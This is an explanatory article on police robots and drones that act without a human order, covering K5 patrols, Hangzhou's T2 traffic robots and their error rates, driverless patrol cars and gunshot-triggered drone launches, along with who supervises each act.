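# Police robots that act without instruction, and their effect on police officers' work

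## What is a police robot, and when does it act without prompting?

A police robot is a machine, used by or for police, that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the physical world. Police use these machines to dispose of bombs, search buildings, watch public places and reach emergencies before officers do. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023), in *Regulating Police Robots*, survey machines that roll, fly, swim and walk, including Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that the New York and Los Angeles police departments have adopted. Many police robots do little unless a person is steering them. Others act without anyone giving an order at the time, for example by patrolling a car park through the night, playing a warning to someone who walks into a closed area, or taking off towards a scene.

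### The sense-think-act test

The definition above is a version of what roboticists call the sense-think-act test, which requires a robot to do all three. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) illustrates the test with two machines that don't meet it. A laptop with a camera can sense and process the world to a degree, but it does not act on it. A remote-control car with a camera senses its surroundings and moves through them, but the person holding the controls does the processing.

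This test fits some police equipment poorly. On Calo's account, a device does not act merely by supplying information, so a fixed roadside camera that reads number plates is not a robot. A patrol machine carrying the same camera is a robot because it moves about, though the effect on a driver's privacy may be much the same. Speech is also hard to classify. Calo points out that people sometimes act just by speaking, as when they agree to a contract aloud, and ordering someone out of a car park over a loudspeaker arguably does more than inform them.

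The remote-control car is at the other end. A strict reading of the test would exclude most bomb-disposal robots, including the kind that Dallas police loaded with explosives in 2016 to kill a gunman. Calo avoids this by treating each part of the test as a matter of degree. For instance, operators on Earth largely steer the Mars rover, but its software can block a command that would drive it off a cliff. Isaacs and colleagues use the broad reading because it puts teleoperated drones and self-driving patrol robots under one heading.

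In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) doubt that there is a right definition of "robot". They argue that any wording will cover too much or too little, or will soon be irrelevant. They cite a California law on social media bots, written so broadly that a person carrying a smartphone might count as a bot, and federal vehicle standards written on the assumption that a human is driving. They advise regulating what machines do rather than what they are. This is good advice for policing, where whether a person ordered a machine's specific action matters more than whether the machine qualifies as a robot.

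### From remote control to unwatched patrol

Police robots vary in how much control a person has over them. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance, though some teleoperated robots make small interventions, such as stopping short of an obstacle the operator has steered towards. A more autonomous robot finds its own way to a destination the operator picks, while the operator follows its progress and can override it. At the highest level of autonomy, the operator sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a site, and the robot carries it out with nobody actively watching.

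One robot can operate at several levels of autonomy in a day. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a robot that a person steers for some tasks, that navigates under supervision for others, and that patrols unsupervised the rest of the time. So if a robot is described as "autonomous," we still know little about how much a person was controlling it during any particular action.

### Unprompted action

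It is more useful to look at each act separately. An unprompted action is one that no person ordered on that occasion, though people set the route, rule or trigger beforehand. It can follow a standing schedule, respond to a preset trigger, or be something that nobody specified.

The K5, a patrol robot from the American company Knightscope, illustrates all three, though the third only weakly. It weighs 420 pounds, stands a little over five feet tall and moves at no more than three miles an hour, according to Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot*, which draws heavily on interviews with the company's founders. Laser and sonar sensors let it map its surroundings and locate itself on the map. It carries cameras, microphones, a loudspeaker and strobe lights, but no weapon.

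Most of what a K5 does is scheduled. Knightscope's engineers set it up for the site, the client chooses the patrol times through a web page, and the robot makes its rounds with no one driving. No one orders a round on the night it happens, because the client scheduled it earlier, perhaps months before. Durham, in *New "K"night Watchman*, described an older K5 that patrolled for two to three hours and then docked itself for a half-hour recharge.

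A trigger is an event, such as a detected offence or a gunshot alert, that makes a robot act. The K5's software can detect a person in a restricted area and send an alert. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* also advertises automated voice warnings and robots that "reposition to where the signal is" before any person has checked what the signal was. This is sales material for corporate security chiefs, so it shows what the company offers but not whether any police force has turned these features on.

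The boundary between a prompted and a triggered act can be very thin. Knightscope also sells a gunshot detector which, a founder told Donaldson, places a shot to within two metres in under two seconds, after which the robot "may be directed to move towards it". He did not specify who or what does the directing. If a dispatcher clicks on a map, a person has ordered the trip. If the alert itself sends the robot, the trip is unprompted, although the machine covers the same ground in the same way. (It would not get there fast. At top speed a K5 needs about two and a half minutes to cover 200 metres.)

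A patrol robot would be acting in an unspecified way if it began to follow a man because his walk resembled, in some respect no programmer had written down, walks that came before thefts in its training data. The K5 doesn't do this, but when a pedestrian steps in front of it, its software works out a way around them that nobody planned. The filtering of alerts may be a more important example. Knightscope, which dismisses 90 percent of conventional security alerts as noise, advertises AI agents that close routine events before they reach a human. If a trained model does the sorting, rather than a written rule, then no one has specified which events a person will never hear about.

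Scheduled patrol is the form of unprompted action that police have clearly used in practice. The police department in Huntington Park, California, signed up for a sixth year with Knightscope, Donaldson reports. The City of Dublin, Ohio, announced two robots that would patrol a parking garage and a riverside park around the clock, with a two-way link to emergency dispatchers. It ended the programme on 12 May 2026 because the robot did not meet the police department's needs, according to WOSU's *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (2026). Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are exploring driverless cars that would follow preset downtown routes and stream video to the department's crime centre, according to *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026).

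Triggered detection is also in use. In their survey, Isaacs and colleagues describe Chinese patrol robots that scan faces for matches in a suspect database, and a Chinese "road patrol robot" that detects moving violations and identifies the drivers. In each case, people decided beforehand what the machine should look for. They also mention South Korean robots designed to detect "abnormal" activity such as aggressive behaviour. This case is less clear, because a person chose the category but software determines what falls into it. A police robot that selects its own enforcement targets without any preset category remains hypothetical.

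### Two meanings of autonomy

People use "autonomy" to mean either acting without a human decision at the time or being hard to predict. These cases show that a robot can have one property without the other. Tasioulas, in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, calls unpredictability the more radical sense of the word and associates it with systems that learn from experience rather than follow a fixed program.

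*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) gives the two properties separate names. Operational autonomy is the degree to which a robot runs without a human operator. Non-deterministic autonomy is the degree to which nobody specified the robot's behaviour in advance. A robot instructed to go "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" has little non-deterministic autonomy, and a robot instructed only to reach a goal has more. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 research papers and found 235 that defined robot autonomy or implied a definition. In 178 of those, autonomy meant the absence of an operator, and in only 18 did it mean unspecified behaviour. So when someone tells a police chief that a robot is autonomous, they probably mean that nobody drives it, but the chief may well think they mean that it thinks for itself.

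A K5 on patrol has a lot of operational autonomy but little of the other kind. Donaldson rates it at "Level 5", the top of the car industry's scale for driving automation. That is generous, because Level 5 means driving anywhere a person could, and the K5 keeps to smooth surfaces on a site that engineers have prepared for it. Even when the route is known exactly, a fixed program can produce unpredictable results because people do unexpected things. If a child runs up to hug the robot, for example, a simple rule can have an odd outcome.

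Calo would drop the word "autonomy" altogether because it suggests that the robot made a decision and had an intention. He prefers "emergence", meaning complex and useful behaviour that arises from simple rules, as it does in an ant colony. The choice of word matters legally because courts deciding whether someone was careless ask what that person could have foreseen. Someone who programs a fixed patrol can foresee most of what the robot will do, but that is much harder to say of someone who deploys a system built to find its own solutions.

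### Humans in the loop and on the loop

Police forces and vendors often answer worries about autonomy by promising that a person remains involved. That person can be "in the loop", meaning the robot must wait for their approval before acting, or "on the loop", meaning the robot acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Some systems fall between the two, giving the person a short time to veto an act before it goes ahead.

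Like autonomy, these arrangements apply to individual acts, not whole machines. Knightscope's brochure describes a supervisor as "the accountable human in the loop". That description fits the later stages of its system, where staff verify an event and decide whether to dispatch someone, but not the automated voice warning, which the company says comes earlier and without human intervention. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, wants human operators to decide both where a police robot patrols and how it interacts with people.

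How well a human on the loop can supervise a robot also depends on how closely they watch it. Donaldson writes that when a police force hires a K5, emergency dispatchers or assigned officers can watch its video live. Dispatchers have other work, though, so they may not be watching. Isaacs and colleagues report that some scholars expect one officer to supervise dozens of robots. An officer who divided an hour evenly among 24 robots would have two and a half minutes for each.

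### What police officers do, and by what right

Police work divides roughly by who starts it. Dispatched work begins when someone calls for help and a dispatcher sends an officer. Officer-initiated work is the stops, checks and patrols that officers begin themselves, including "hot spot" policing, which is heavy patrol of the few small areas where crime concentrates. The division matters for robots because the K5 takes on patrol work. No caller has asked for a patrol, so whoever decides to send it has to justify it.

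Officers also have discretion, a lawful freedom to choose whether and how to enforce a rule. An officer who sees a car with a broken tail light can write a ticket, give a warning, or drive on to something more urgent. Discretion lets officers show sense and mercy, but it also allows bias. Isaacs and colleagues cite research that American police are more likely to stop, search and arrest Black people. They accept that a robot could in theory make enforcement more even, because it reacts to a trigger and exercises no discretion on the spot. But somebody still chose the trigger and the neighbourhood where it operates, so much of the discretion has moved from the officer on the street to the people who configure the machine, who are harder for the public to see.

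A sworn officer is a public official who has taken an oath and has legal police powers, such as arrest. A private security guard usually has little more power than any other citizen, apart from whatever authority the property owner passes on. In the United States, a guard can tell a trespasser to leave and can sometimes hold a suspect until police arrive, under rules that vary by state. The constitutional limits on search and seizure apply to officers but generally not to guards. Officers answer to a chief, a city government and the courts, while guards answer mainly to their employer and its client.

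A robot has no powers of either sort. Dublin's robot wore police patches, which may have made it look official but did not give it the power to arrest anyone. Knightscope acknowledges in its own sales pitch that a machine cannot "carry the authority to act".

One worry is that accountability becomes unclear. Suppose a K5 on a police contract knocks someone down. The department chose the patrol hours, the company wrote the software and still owns the machine, and a dispatcher could have been watching the video but was busy. None of them ordered the robot to be where it was at that moment. Calo describes the general problem as a victim with no perpetrator to whom the law can attribute the harm.

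The other worry is that robots displace public officers. Dublin's deputy police chief, Greg Lattanzi, said the city's robots would help the department make the most of its resources, WHIO-TV reported. Knightscope's chief executive wants a million robots nationwide to ease the demands on human police. The company rents its robots for $650 to $5,500 a month. A city that rents them for patrols might free its officers for other work or hire fewer of them. Either way, a contractor would be doing some of the work that sworn officers used to do.

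## How does a robot on the street decide to watch, warn or report someone?

A robot's sensors record the scene, and its software sorts the people and vehicles in it into categories, such as "rider without a helmet". A rule that someone wrote beforehand links each category to a response, which may be a spoken warning, a stored record or an alert to a person. An error at one step usually carries into the next. If the software mistakes a dark helmet for hair, the robot will warn a rider who has done nothing wrong.

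The main working example is in Hangzhou, in eastern China, where 15 traffic robots went on duty on 1 May 2026. The model, the T2 from local company SUPCON Information, is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and rolls on four wheels. Its jointed arms make police hand signals in time with the traffic lights. According to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, the robots move between preset positions at a junction without remote control. Police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

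### From the camera to the police centre

The T2 watches a junction through cameras and radar and processes the data on board. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors. Traffic must also block its view, since the robot is under two metres tall and can't see over a bus.

Next, the software looks for particular offences. SUPCON lists riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles stopped over the line and pedestrians crossing against the signal. Huanqiu's *全国首支机器人交警中队,正式上岗*, a Chinese news report on the launch, adds pedestrians lingering in the car lanes. The developers studied 28 junctions and collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). The range of that data matters because recognition software is trained on examples and often performs poorly on scenes unlike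 them. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor quoted in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, says AI systems can perform "miserably" outside their training data. She was speaking about security robots in general, but the T2 might have similar trouble recognising a helmet under a rain cape.

Software of this kind normally gives each sighting a score, and its designers choose how high the score must be before the robot reacts. With a lower threshold, the robot misses fewer offenders but warns more people who did nothing wrong. Choosing the threshold is partly a decision about policing, though an engineer may make it.

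The rule can also give the wrong result when the software has detected everything correctly. A rider stopped beyond the line may have moved there to let an ambulance through. Passenger offences are even harder to judge, because Huanqiu describes the offence as carrying someone illegally, which implies that some passengers are legal. If the law allows a child on the back, for instance, the software has to estimate the passenger's age from a camera image.

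When the software finds an offence, the T2 speaks through a directional loudspeaker without waiting for anyone's approval. A People's Daily reporter saw this happen while a police officer, Chen Sanchuan, was explaining the robot. It announced, "The gentleman in black, your vehicle has gone past the stop line," and asked the rider to reverse, which he did. The robot had to identify the right person as well as the offence, and if two men in black had been waiting at the line, the wrong one might have moved.

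If the rider ignores three reminders, the system stores a record of the violation and sends it to an early warning centre run by the city's traffic police. The reminders give people a chance to correct themselves, which Cao Hui, who heads SUPCON's unmanned-systems centre, says is the aim. But some offences are much easier to correct than others. A rider over the stop line can quickly roll back, while one who left home without a helmet can only get off and push. A rider who speeds away on green after one reminder may never get three, unless the system recognises them at the next junction. So the riders reported to the police may be those who waited longest at the lights, not necessarily the worst offenders.

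Popa (2026) explains in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that the robot issues no fine and a person at the centre decides what happens next. Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. In the previous section's terms, a human is in the loop for the penalty and at most on the loop for the warning.

Even "on the loop" may overstate how closely people supervised the robots. eWeek's *China Deploys 'Robot Police' to Manage Holiday Traffic Surge* repeats Hangzhou Daily figures that the robots issued 11,897 warnings in three days, or one every minute and 43 seconds. At that pace, three days would allow only about 2,500 warnings, so the interval must be an average for each robot. With all 15 working, the squad issued a warning roughly every seven seconds, too fast for anyone at a central platform to check each one before the robot spoke.

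The person who reviews a stored record has more time but may still miss mistakes. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, and a file labeled "no helmet, three warnings ignored" makes this more likely. The reviewer also depends on what the robot kept. A close-up of the rider's head could show whether the rider wore a helmet but would leave out the ambulance.

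### How many of the warnings are wrong?

By August 2026 SUPCON was claiming that the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings and that two kinds of violation had fallen by over 40 percent. Reuters could not independently verify the figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its questions. SUPCON says the robots recognise violations with more than 95 percent accuracy, but it gave Reuters no false-alarm rate.

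The warning total presumably counts each reminder, so a rider who ignores three would add three to it. Each robot gave about 260 warnings a day in those three busy days in May, but the 170,000 warnings over the whole period to late August average about 100 per robot per day. Holiday crowds, idle robots or better-behaved riders could explain the difference. In late June, eight weeks after the launch, People's Daily reported more than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service. That is only 43 hours per robot, so the figure probably describes the first few days.

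A robot that is more than 95 percent accurate can still be wrong in more than one warning in 20. Suppose 1,000 riders pass a robot and 5 percent of them, or 50, are breaking the helmet rule. Suppose also that the robot is right about 95 percent of offenders and 95 percent of everyone else. On average, it will flag 47.5 of the 50 offenders and 47.5 of the 950 riders who are wearing helmets, so half of its warnings will go to innocent riders.

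The innocent riders are much less likely to get a warning than the offenders, but there are 19 times as many of them. In general, let *p* be the share of riders who break the rule, *s* the chance that the robot flags an offender, and *f* the chance that it flags someone who has done nothing wrong. Then:

share of warnings that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

With *s* at 95 percent and *f* at 5 percent, the result depends heavily on how common the offence is:

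| Share of riders breaking the rule | Offenders flagged per 1,000 riders | Innocent riders flagged per 1,000 | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 3% | 28.5 | 48.5 | 63% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |

A robot's warnings become less reliable as it succeeds in reducing violations. If the share of riders breaking the rule fell from 5 percent to 3 percent, the share of wrong warnings would rise from 50 to 63 percent with no change in the software. For the same reason, more of the robot's warnings would be wrong at a junction where nearly everyone wears a helmet than at one where half the riders don't. A police force that tests a robot at the junction with the highest rate of violations and then uses it across the city should expect a higher share of wrong warnings.

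These numbers are illustrative, and the true rates in Hangzhou could be far better, but we can't work them out from "accuracy" alone. In the usual technical sense, accuracy is the share of all riders, offenders and innocent people together, that the software classifies correctly. If 5 percent of riders offend, a robot that never warned anybody would be 95 percent accurate. Two robots that each make 40 mistakes per 1,000 riders, 50 of whom offend, are both 96 percent accurate. If one misses 40 offenders and warns no innocent riders, all ten of its warnings are right. If the other catches every offender but also flags 40 innocent riders, 40 of its 90 warnings are wrong.

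SUPCON may mean something else by the word. If its staff checked a sample of warnings and found that over 95 percent were correct, fewer than 8,500 of the 170,000 would be wrong, compared with 85,000 if half were wrong, as in the example. The claim could also refer to single images. Software that is wrong about 5 percent of images, independently each time, would misjudge about 40 percent of riders at least once if it looked at ten images of each. Designers usually deal with this by requiring the same result from several images. To find out which figure is right, someone would have to watch a random sample of all the riders who passed, including those who got no warning, and compare their judgements with the robot's.

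The three-reminder rule should make the police records more reliable than the warnings. It is good at removing momentary glitches but poor at removing mistakes about unusual clothing or equipment. The same camera films the same rider in the same light each time, so if the software misreads a hood once, it will probably misread it all three times. With a 5 percent chance of error at each reminder, only one innocent rider in 8,000 would fail all three, but only if the errors were independent.

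A false warning briefly annoys a rider and perhaps embarrasses them, which may be acceptable if it means more riders wear helmets. A false record that leads to a fine is more serious. Chen, the Hangzhou officer, says people accept the robots' reminders more readily because they are "objective and direct". If so, the public is trusting the robots without having seen their error rate.

### Traffic robots in other Chinese cities

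SUPCON says nearly 50 of its robots work in about eight cities, and other companies make robots that do similar jobs. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) describes SkyEnGen robots that patrol near a museum. They detect e-bike riders without helmets and people running red lights, and give them spoken reminders.

A traffic robot in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, blows a sharp whistle when it detects a violation and then makes a corrective gesture, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang*. The whistle gets attention quickly but doesn't identify anyone, so riders must work out from the gesture whom it concerns. For now, the robot handles routine tasks and leaves more complex enforcement to officers. The authorities plan to have robots collect evidence of violations and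 help with drunk-driving checks. A mistaken record would do much more harm than a mistaken whistle, because it could be used against someone at a hearing.

Hangzhou has also tried a walking humanoid, Hangxing No. 2, which DEEP Robotics developed with the local traffic authorities. It worked at the city's marathon on 1 November 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, reports that it can patrol preset routes and detect pedestrians crossing the road or vehicles cutting in. It also broadcasts safety advice automatically. If that advice goes to the whole crowd, a false detection does little harm, since the robot isn't accusing anyone in particular. DEEP Robotics says the robot can withstand heavy rain and work at temperatures from −20 to 55 degrees Celsius, but this doesn't mean its software can still detect who is crossing in a downpour.

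### Robots that enforce a list

Knightscope's K5, the patrol robot from the previous section, mostly looks for people and things that shouldn't be there. New York police tested one in 2023, and Route Fifty's *NYPD pilots GPS darts, autonomous patroller and reintroduces robot dog* (2023) reports that officers set its path, which it followed until someone deactivated it or it needed to recharge. The K5 can spot people in restricted areas. It can also check number plates, and the identifying codes that phones and other devices transmit, against lists of approved and denied ones.

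Checking a number plate against a list is easier than recognising a missing helmet, but it fails in other ways. The camera can misread a character, or the list can be out of date. A match identifies only the car or phone, which someone other than its owner may be using. Many phones now change their identifying code regularly to prevent tracking, so a robot may class a regular visitor's phone as unknown.

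A K5 starts its rounds and sends alerts by itself, and a person then decides whether to send help. That person may not work for the police. In Charlotte, North Carolina, Knightscope monitors the robot it supplied to a private development, according to Axios' *Charlotte's robot takeover* (2026). An alert may also reach nobody. In 2019 a woman in Huntington Park, California, pressed the emergency button on the police department's K5 to report a fight, and the robot reportedly told her to step out of the way. The police chief said the button was not yet connected to the department.

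A robot can also respond poorly to an alarm that should summon it. San Antonio's airport tested a K5 for a month in 2024. An airport spokesperson said in 404 Media's report that the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded, and that it had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around.

Daxbot, an Oregon company, makes smaller security robots. In a widely shared video from Tempe, Arizona, one of them orders a man to "leave the premises" of a business campus. Software can detect a missing helmet or a person standing in a courtyard, but trespassing depends on whether the person has permission to be there, which a camera can't show. The robot has to rely on a substitute, such as a closing time or a list of faces, and each of these will sometimes be wrong about a late worker or an invited guest.

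It's also unclear who gave the order. Daxbot sells its robots with "24/7 human overwatch" (*Salem Center Deploys Oregon-Made Dax Robots to Enhance Guest Safety*), so a remote employee could have triggered the message or spoken it. An automatic order would have sounded much the same to the man. Adam Pioth, who posted the video, visited often and later noticed that the robots no longer shouted at him but stopped, faced him and rolled slowly on. Someone may have turned off the spoken order but left the detection running.

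According to 404 Media, three Daxbots in a public car park in Salem, Oregon, recorded number plates, photographed vehicles breaking the car park's rules and shared data with the police. Because they did more of their work silently, a driver might never have known that there was a record, whereas a rider in Hangzhou hears three reminders, and can object or comply, before a record goes to the police.

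### Driverless patrol cars

The driverless cars that police in Raleigh proposed in October 2026 would do less by themselves than the T2 does. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* outlines a plan in which the cars would drive without instruction, but people watching live video would decide whether anything in it mattered. Most of the footage would show nothing important, and a tired viewer might miss something that was.

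In October 2025, the sheriff's office in Miami-Dade County, Florida, unveiled a marked patrol car called the PUG, short for "Police Unmanned Ground vehicle". The car comes from Policing Lab, a nonprofit founded by police and technology experts, and uses self-driving equipment from Perrone Robotics. It navigates with laser sensors, radar, cameras and GPS. It also carries thermal and 360-degree cameras, a number-plate reader and a tethered drone. Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026) adds that the car could later carry a microphone system that detects gunshots.

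*Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* (Cetoute, 2025) reported that a deputy would ride along in the PUG for at least the first year and that the car would not join high-speed pursuits. WLRN's *Nation's first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026) reported that the car was still not active in the field by January 2026. A partner at Policing Lab told WLRN that it "cannot and will not pull over a vehicle or issue tickets".

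Under the plan, the car would first spend six months at community events, then six months to a year on a closed course with a safety driver, and would eventually patrol with nobody inside. Policing Lab expects it to run for up to 22 hours a day, or about 8,000 hours a year, and to focus at first on places with little patrol or a lot of property crime, particularly between 2 and 3 a.m. It would keep to preset routes and speed limits within a digital boundary, and an on-duty deputy could take control remotely.

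Policing Lab is aiming for what the car industry calls Level 3 and Level 4 automation. A Level 4 car handles everything within its approved area and conditions, including coming to a safe stop. A Level 3 car may signal for a person to take over, and that person has to be ready. If nobody is in the car, the remote deputy must take over, so the deputy can't be busy with something else when the signal comes.

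Besides driving, the PUG is designed for automated "situational awareness, reporting, and patrol" and a connection to police databases, according to Policing Lab's advertising. WLRN reports that the system will store patrol routes, video and AI alerts. The PUG could therefore eventually check every plate it passes against a list, as the K5 does, but while driving at city speeds. It would send any match to the crime centre automatically, but a stop would still need an officer.

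Dubai police introduced a similar arrangement in October 2023, using electric driverless cars to patrol residential areas, according to Police Chief Magazine's *AI on Patrol*. If a car detects something that needs investigation, it alerts a command centre. This description does not specify what counts as needing investigation, the step where a mistaken category can do the most harm. A false number-plate match is easy to trace afterwards by comparing the plate with the list, but an officer responding to a car's report that someone is behaving oddly at night has much less to check.

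### What language models add

Hangzhou's robots can also hold a conversation. A person taps "Talk to Me" on the touchscreen and asks a question aloud. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, interprets the question, and the robot combines it with live traffic and location data to answer in speech, text and pictures. People's Daily reports that when someone asked the way to West Lake Cultural Square, the robot suggested two metro lines and offered a more detailed route if the person named an exact destination.

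Older machines could play recorded messages, but visitors had to choose from a prewritten menu. A language model can respond to questions that nobody anticipated, and one that works in several languages can help tourists, as Shanghai's robots do in English and Chinese. Giving directions is the core function of the robots near West Lake, but People's Daily reported that in 647.7 hours they answered just over 2,000 questions and gave more than 25,000 warnings.

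A robot that converses can make errors that a recorded message can't. A language model can give a false answer as fluently as a true one, because it produces likely wording and does not necessarily look up the rule. A wrong answer about a metro line might waste half an hour, but the T2, which wears a police cap, also answers questions about parking and traffic rules. If it wrongly tells a rider that she may carry her son on the back, the next robot along the road could warn her for doing so. She might also find it hard to prove what the first robot said, unless the system kept the conversation.

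Noise at a busy junction is another problem, because the robot may mishear a place name and give directions to the wrong place. People can also try to talk a model out of its instructions, and some will do so for fun. A more serious mistake would be to treat an emergency as small talk. The T2 sensibly has a separate emergency function that connects people to the police, but someone in a panic may press the wrong button and reach the chatbot instead. Policing Lab is considering a panel on the PUG where people could report both emergencies and minor incidents. If a language model sorts those reports, it will need a quick way to pass uncertain cases to a dispatcher.

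SUPCON's 95 percent figure covers the recognition of violations, not conversation, which is harder to test. An engineer can play every recorded warning before the robot leaves the factory, but can only sample the answers a language model might give, and the model may answer the same question differently the next time.

In Hangzhou, detection and conversation appear to be handled by separate systems. People's Daily attributes the detection of offences to visual recognition software and the conversation to the language model, so a false answer about parking shouldn't put anyone's record in the police centre. That separation is a design choice, and newer models that handle images as well as text make it easier to drop. A police force could then describe what it wanted in ordinary words, such as "warn anyone who is blocking the pavement", without paying an engineer to build a detector. But the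 model would have to decide what counts as blocking, including whether a man in a wheelchair waiting for a bus is doing it.

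## How can a police drone take off without an officer's order?

A police drone can take off without an officer's order if its software launches it in response to an alert, such as a gunshot detection. Companies sell systems that do this, but in most programmes a person still decides whether to send the drone, and software then does much of the flying.

Police use the term "drone as first responder" (DFR) for programmes that send a drone from a fixed dock to an incident, often before officers arrive. Chula Vista, California, launched the first US programme in 2018, according to Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* The trade news site DroneXL (2026) reported that Axon, a police equipment company that sells DFR systems, told shareholders in early 2026 that a mission begins about every 30 seconds in the United States. That would be nearly 2,900 flights a day.

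### From the dock to the scene and back

The dock is a protective box, usually on a roof, where the drone waits and recharges. People choose its site long before any flight, and the choice affects who lives under the flight paths. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief written for the US Justice Department, describes how police in Brookhaven, Georgia, mapped calls from the public alongside work officers had started themselves. The busiest areas were the same on both maps, so the department put its two launch sites there. The sites cover about half the city.

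Most flights begin with an emergency call. In Brookhaven, an operator listens to the call live and mentally checks factors such as the type of call and the responding officers' safety. If a drone would help, the operator asks a pilot on the roof to launch it. Other departments launch drones from a remote control room, but in most of them people still choose which calls get a drone.

Software plays a bigger part in the flight. In Campbell, California, the box opens and the drone takes "a pre-programmed route to our call", the programme's manager says in *Drone Debrief*, an article from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace. When the drone arrives, someone watches the video and tells officers what it shows. Miami Beach splits this work between a civilian who flies the drone and a sworn officer who handles the radio.

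| Step | Who or what usually decides | What more automated systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | People choose the site; software manages charging | Sensors on the dock also report the weather |
| Call or alert | A person judges whether it needs a drone | Software picks out the calls that need one |
| Launch | A pilot gives the command | A trigger launches the drone |
| Flight | A pilot steers, or software follows a route to a point the pilot chose | Software takes the destination from the alert |
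| Video | A person watches and informs officers | Software also reads number plates |
| Return | A pilot recalls the drone | Software brings it back if the battery runs low or the signal drops |

A department can therefore call its drones autonomous when only the flight is automated. For a drone to take off without an officer's order, software has to make the decision in the third row, and usually the one in the second row too.

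### Who orders the launch?

In Omaha, Nebraska, a pilot launches the drone after a gunshot alert from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones made by SoundThinking. The company's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder* describes the process. Software locates the sound and a human reviewer confirms that it was gunfire, all within about 60 seconds. The alert then appears on the police drone dashboard. A pilot can launch the drone in about 20 seconds, and it climbs to 200 feet and flies itself to the location.

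Omaha's chief drone pilot, Frank Peck, says the drone typically arrives within 90 seconds. He must be counting from the alert or the launch, because counting from the shot would leave only ten seconds for the flight. The drone therefore probably arrives two and a half to three minutes after the shot. An automatic launch would save at most 20 seconds.

Police in Pueblo, Colorado, have connected the gunfire detection system ShotSpotter to drones from BRINC, an American manufacturer, but a person must approve each launch. Before approving a launch, that person can check for problems such as too much wind, another mission in the area, or an alert beyond the drones' reach, according to SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration*. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, expects the connection to allow automatic launches once it is fully operational.

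BRINC's April 2026 sales page, *DFR Gunshot Response*, advertises an "automated response to machine-generated calls" with "no re-interpretation of the event". But in Pueblo, the page's real-world example, a person does interpret the event before the drone leaves. BRINC doesn't specify who, if anyone, approves the launch in the advertised system.

Flock Safety, which had DFR contracts with 85 police departments when Law360 spoke to it, also sells automation that its customers don't have to use. CJTTEC describes Flock's Aerodome software as able to decide whether an emergency call warrants a drone and then launch the nearest one. But Firehouse's *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls* (2025) shows that when Flock announced the addition of live emergency calls to Aerodome in April 2025, it described a pilot reading the transcript and launching the drone with a mouse click.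 The pilot can do this before the dispatcher has finished typing up the call, which saves time but gives the pilot less information. For example, a caller who reports a man with a gun may realise half a minute later that the man is carrying a drill.

Miami Beach police fly most drone missions by hand, but CJTTEC describes a trial of automatic launches for officers who want backup at a traffic stop. The officer's body camera broadcasts its location, and a drone can launch and fly there without anyone steering it. Nobody in the drone centre orders the flight, but it is only partly unprompted because the officer has asked for help.

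The software company FlytBase has announced a citywide system for Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, that can automatically send a nearby drone when ShotSpotter detects gunfire, according to DroneDJ's *Hear a gunshot?* The announcement describes a design and gives no results. If Montevideo's alerts go through the same review as Omaha's, a person will check them before launch, but only to decide whether the sound was a gunshot. Software would have to judge the wind, the other air traffic and whether the flight was worth making.

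### When the alert is wrong

Suppose someone sets off a firework behind a block of flats. The microphones pick up the bang, the software classes it as gunfire, and the reviewer, who has little more than a recording, agrees. A drone flies over and films two people on a balcony and a man walking to his car. None of them has done anything, but the person watching the video is looking for a gunman. SoundThinking suggests that a drone at a real shooting might show "a person walking away from the area". That person could be the gunman or almost anyone who lives nearby.

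The video may reveal the mistake. If it shows teenagers with a box of fireworks, the operator can tell officers to slow down. An empty street is harder to interpret, because a gunman may already have left. Thermal cameras can sometimes pick out warm shell casings, as one did on Pueblo's first flight to a gunshot alert, but some guns don't eject casings.

Independent audits have found that police can confirm only a small share of ShotSpotter alerts. Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and reported that about 9 percent led to evidence of a gun crime. A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller found that police had confirmed as shootings 13 percent of the alerts they answered in June 2023. An unconfirmed alert could be a car backfiring, or a real shot that officers couldn't confirm because they arrived too late or missed a casing in the dark.

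SoundThinking's figures from Pueblo have the same ambiguity. Over two years the city had 3,383 alerts, but police received emergency calls about only 608 of them. BRINC concludes that most of the incidents would have gone unaddressed without gunshot detection. It may be right, since many people don't report gunfire, but its conclusion assumes that every alert was gunfire. If many of the alerts were fireworks, we would also expect few people to call the police. Officers recovered over 4,300 casings, so some of the alerts were certainly real, but one shooting can leave dozens of casings.

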